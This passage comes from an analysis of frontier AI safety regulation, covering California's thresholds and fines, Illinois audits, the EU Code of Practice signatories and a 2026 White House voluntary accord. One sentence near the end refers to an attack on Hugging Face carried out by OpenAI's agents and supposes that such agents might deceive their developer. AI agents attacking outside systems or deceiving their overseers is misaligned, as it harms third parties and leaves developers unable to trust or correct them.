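California's thresholds exempt some companies that may be important from some or all of the law's duties. A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $400 million has to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. A developer that never uses more than 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model has no duties under the law, however much it earns.

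The state fines are small for the largest developers. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company could face several fines at once, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity, but the fine alone wouldn't deter a developer that wanted to avoid spending $10 million on a safeguard. The European maximum is far larger, at $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue.

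### Publication or protection

The state laws mostly require companies to publish their plans, describe them truthfully and follow them. California can fine large developers that break their own frameworks, so promises that once could be enforced only through public criticism now have some legal force.

This favors companies with vague frameworks. xAI's single vague statement about security would be very hard to violate, while Amazon's detailed commitments give a prosecutor much more to check. A company can also loosen its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

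Illinois tries to solve part of this problem with its audits. Under the text that preceded the signed law, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, its pay can't depend on its findings, and it must have access to the unredacted documents. That text also requires the developer to publish the auditor's report, with any necessary redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The audit could expose a company that ignores its own framework, but it would do less about a company that follows a weak one, since the auditor mainly checks compliance. In the chemical industry, compulsory outside certification of procedures had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents.

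The European Code has stricter requirements for a framework's content. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes its rule that companies must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must also estimate when they might build a model that passes their highest level, so that authorities can prepare. Under the Code, companies may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, which is closer to the old pause commitments than anything in the state laws. But each company still sets its own levels and decides whether the risks are acceptable. None of these laws goes as far as Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases.

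### Who signed the European Code

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Two of the five holdouts, xAI and Mistral, had agreed to the part of the Code that deals with severe risks, but the Future of Life Institute still gave both failing grades. These grades don't show that the European rules have failed, because the Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the European Commission could impose fines. Companies also submit their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and don't always have to publish them, so Mistral could follow the Code and still look like a holdout to outsiders.

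| Developer | American state laws | European rules | Chinese rules | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Almost certainly covered | Signed the safety chapter | Not a Chinese developer | Signed through SpaceX |
| Mistral | Depends on computing power and revenue | Signed the Code | Not a Chinese developer | Not a signatory |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent's revenue is high enough; depends on computing power | Act applies to powerful models it offers in Europe | Registration and security assessment | Not a signatory |
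| DeepSeek, Z.ai | Depends on computing power and revenue | Act applies to powerful models they offer in Europe | Registration and security assessment | Not signatories |

Even a law that applies to foreign developers may be difficult to enforce abroad. A state attorney general can sue a Chinese company but may struggle to collect from it if it has no American office or bank account, and a court order wouldn't remove its model weights from the internet. Illinois plans to publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. A foreign developer could ignore the list, but its American business customers might take it into account.

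### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. The document, which is under 400 words long, also asks companies to make sure their AI systems don't hack others "in unintended ways", according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

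Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". They note that companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should put so much faith in self-policing.

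*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. Supporters of the race to the top might welcome Meta's new role, because the company had been slow to publish a safety framework and had refused the European Code. But a company that expects regulation also has good reason to write a short voluntary text first.

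The accord originally had no dates. In December the six companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

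The promises could make the most difference at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no meaningful safety team. The Seoul commitments suggest that a public deadline can get large American companies to act, at least when the task is easy to check. Outsiders can find out whether xAI has hired an auditor but may not be able to tell whether the auditor sees anything important. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

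The accord calls for audits sooner than the law does, because Illinois won't require them until 2028. But Illinois had enacted that requirement nearly three months before the companies signed, so they were promising to start something they knew they would probably have to do anyway.

### Two readings of the same laws

The findings in SB 53 contain support for both sides. The legislature recognized that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". But it also found that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory.

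Supporters of the race to the top can fairly count the law as a success. METR and Karnofsky wanted companies to try out practices that governments could later require, and California required many of them two years after Anthropic published the RSP. The governor had vetoed SB 1047, which would have given the state stronger powers before companies had much experience with them.

Supporters of regulation can answer that the legislature had to act because voluntary practice was uneven. They can add that governments didn't need Anthropic's example to start regulating. China's registration rule took effect a month before Anthropic published the RSP, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. However, neither began with anything like a catastrophic-risk framework, and company practice probably helped supply that part of the later rules.

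Enforcement could help distinguish these explanations. One test would compare developers just above California's thresholds with similar developers just below them. If those below also publish good frameworks and run strong safeguards, imitation is working without the law, but if only those above do, the law is responsible. There may be too few companies near the thresholds for a firm answer, but even two or three cases would be informative.

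The first Illinois audits could show whether the leading companies already do what they promised voluntarily. If they do, their frameworks were worth copying into law, but if auditors find large gaps, legislators may have copied documents that overstated the companies' safety work. It will also matter whether xAI responds to an audit by strengthening its safeguards or only by improving its paperwork.

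Researchers should also watch whether frameworks become vaguer once companies can be fined for breaking them. Anthropic now keeps a separate framework for regulators, which may let it set more ambitious goals in its voluntary RSP with less legal risk. If other companies do the same, their legal frameworks could become a modest minimum while they keep competing on the voluntary ones. If they instead remove specific promises, the law will have weakened the practice it was meant to spread.

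California's reports may not help much. The state will begin publishing yearly summaries of serious incidents in January 2027, but they won't name companies. Most types of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably wouldn't qualify, unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The Illinois audit reports should be more useful because each will cover a single named company, but developers don't have to commission the first ones until 2028.
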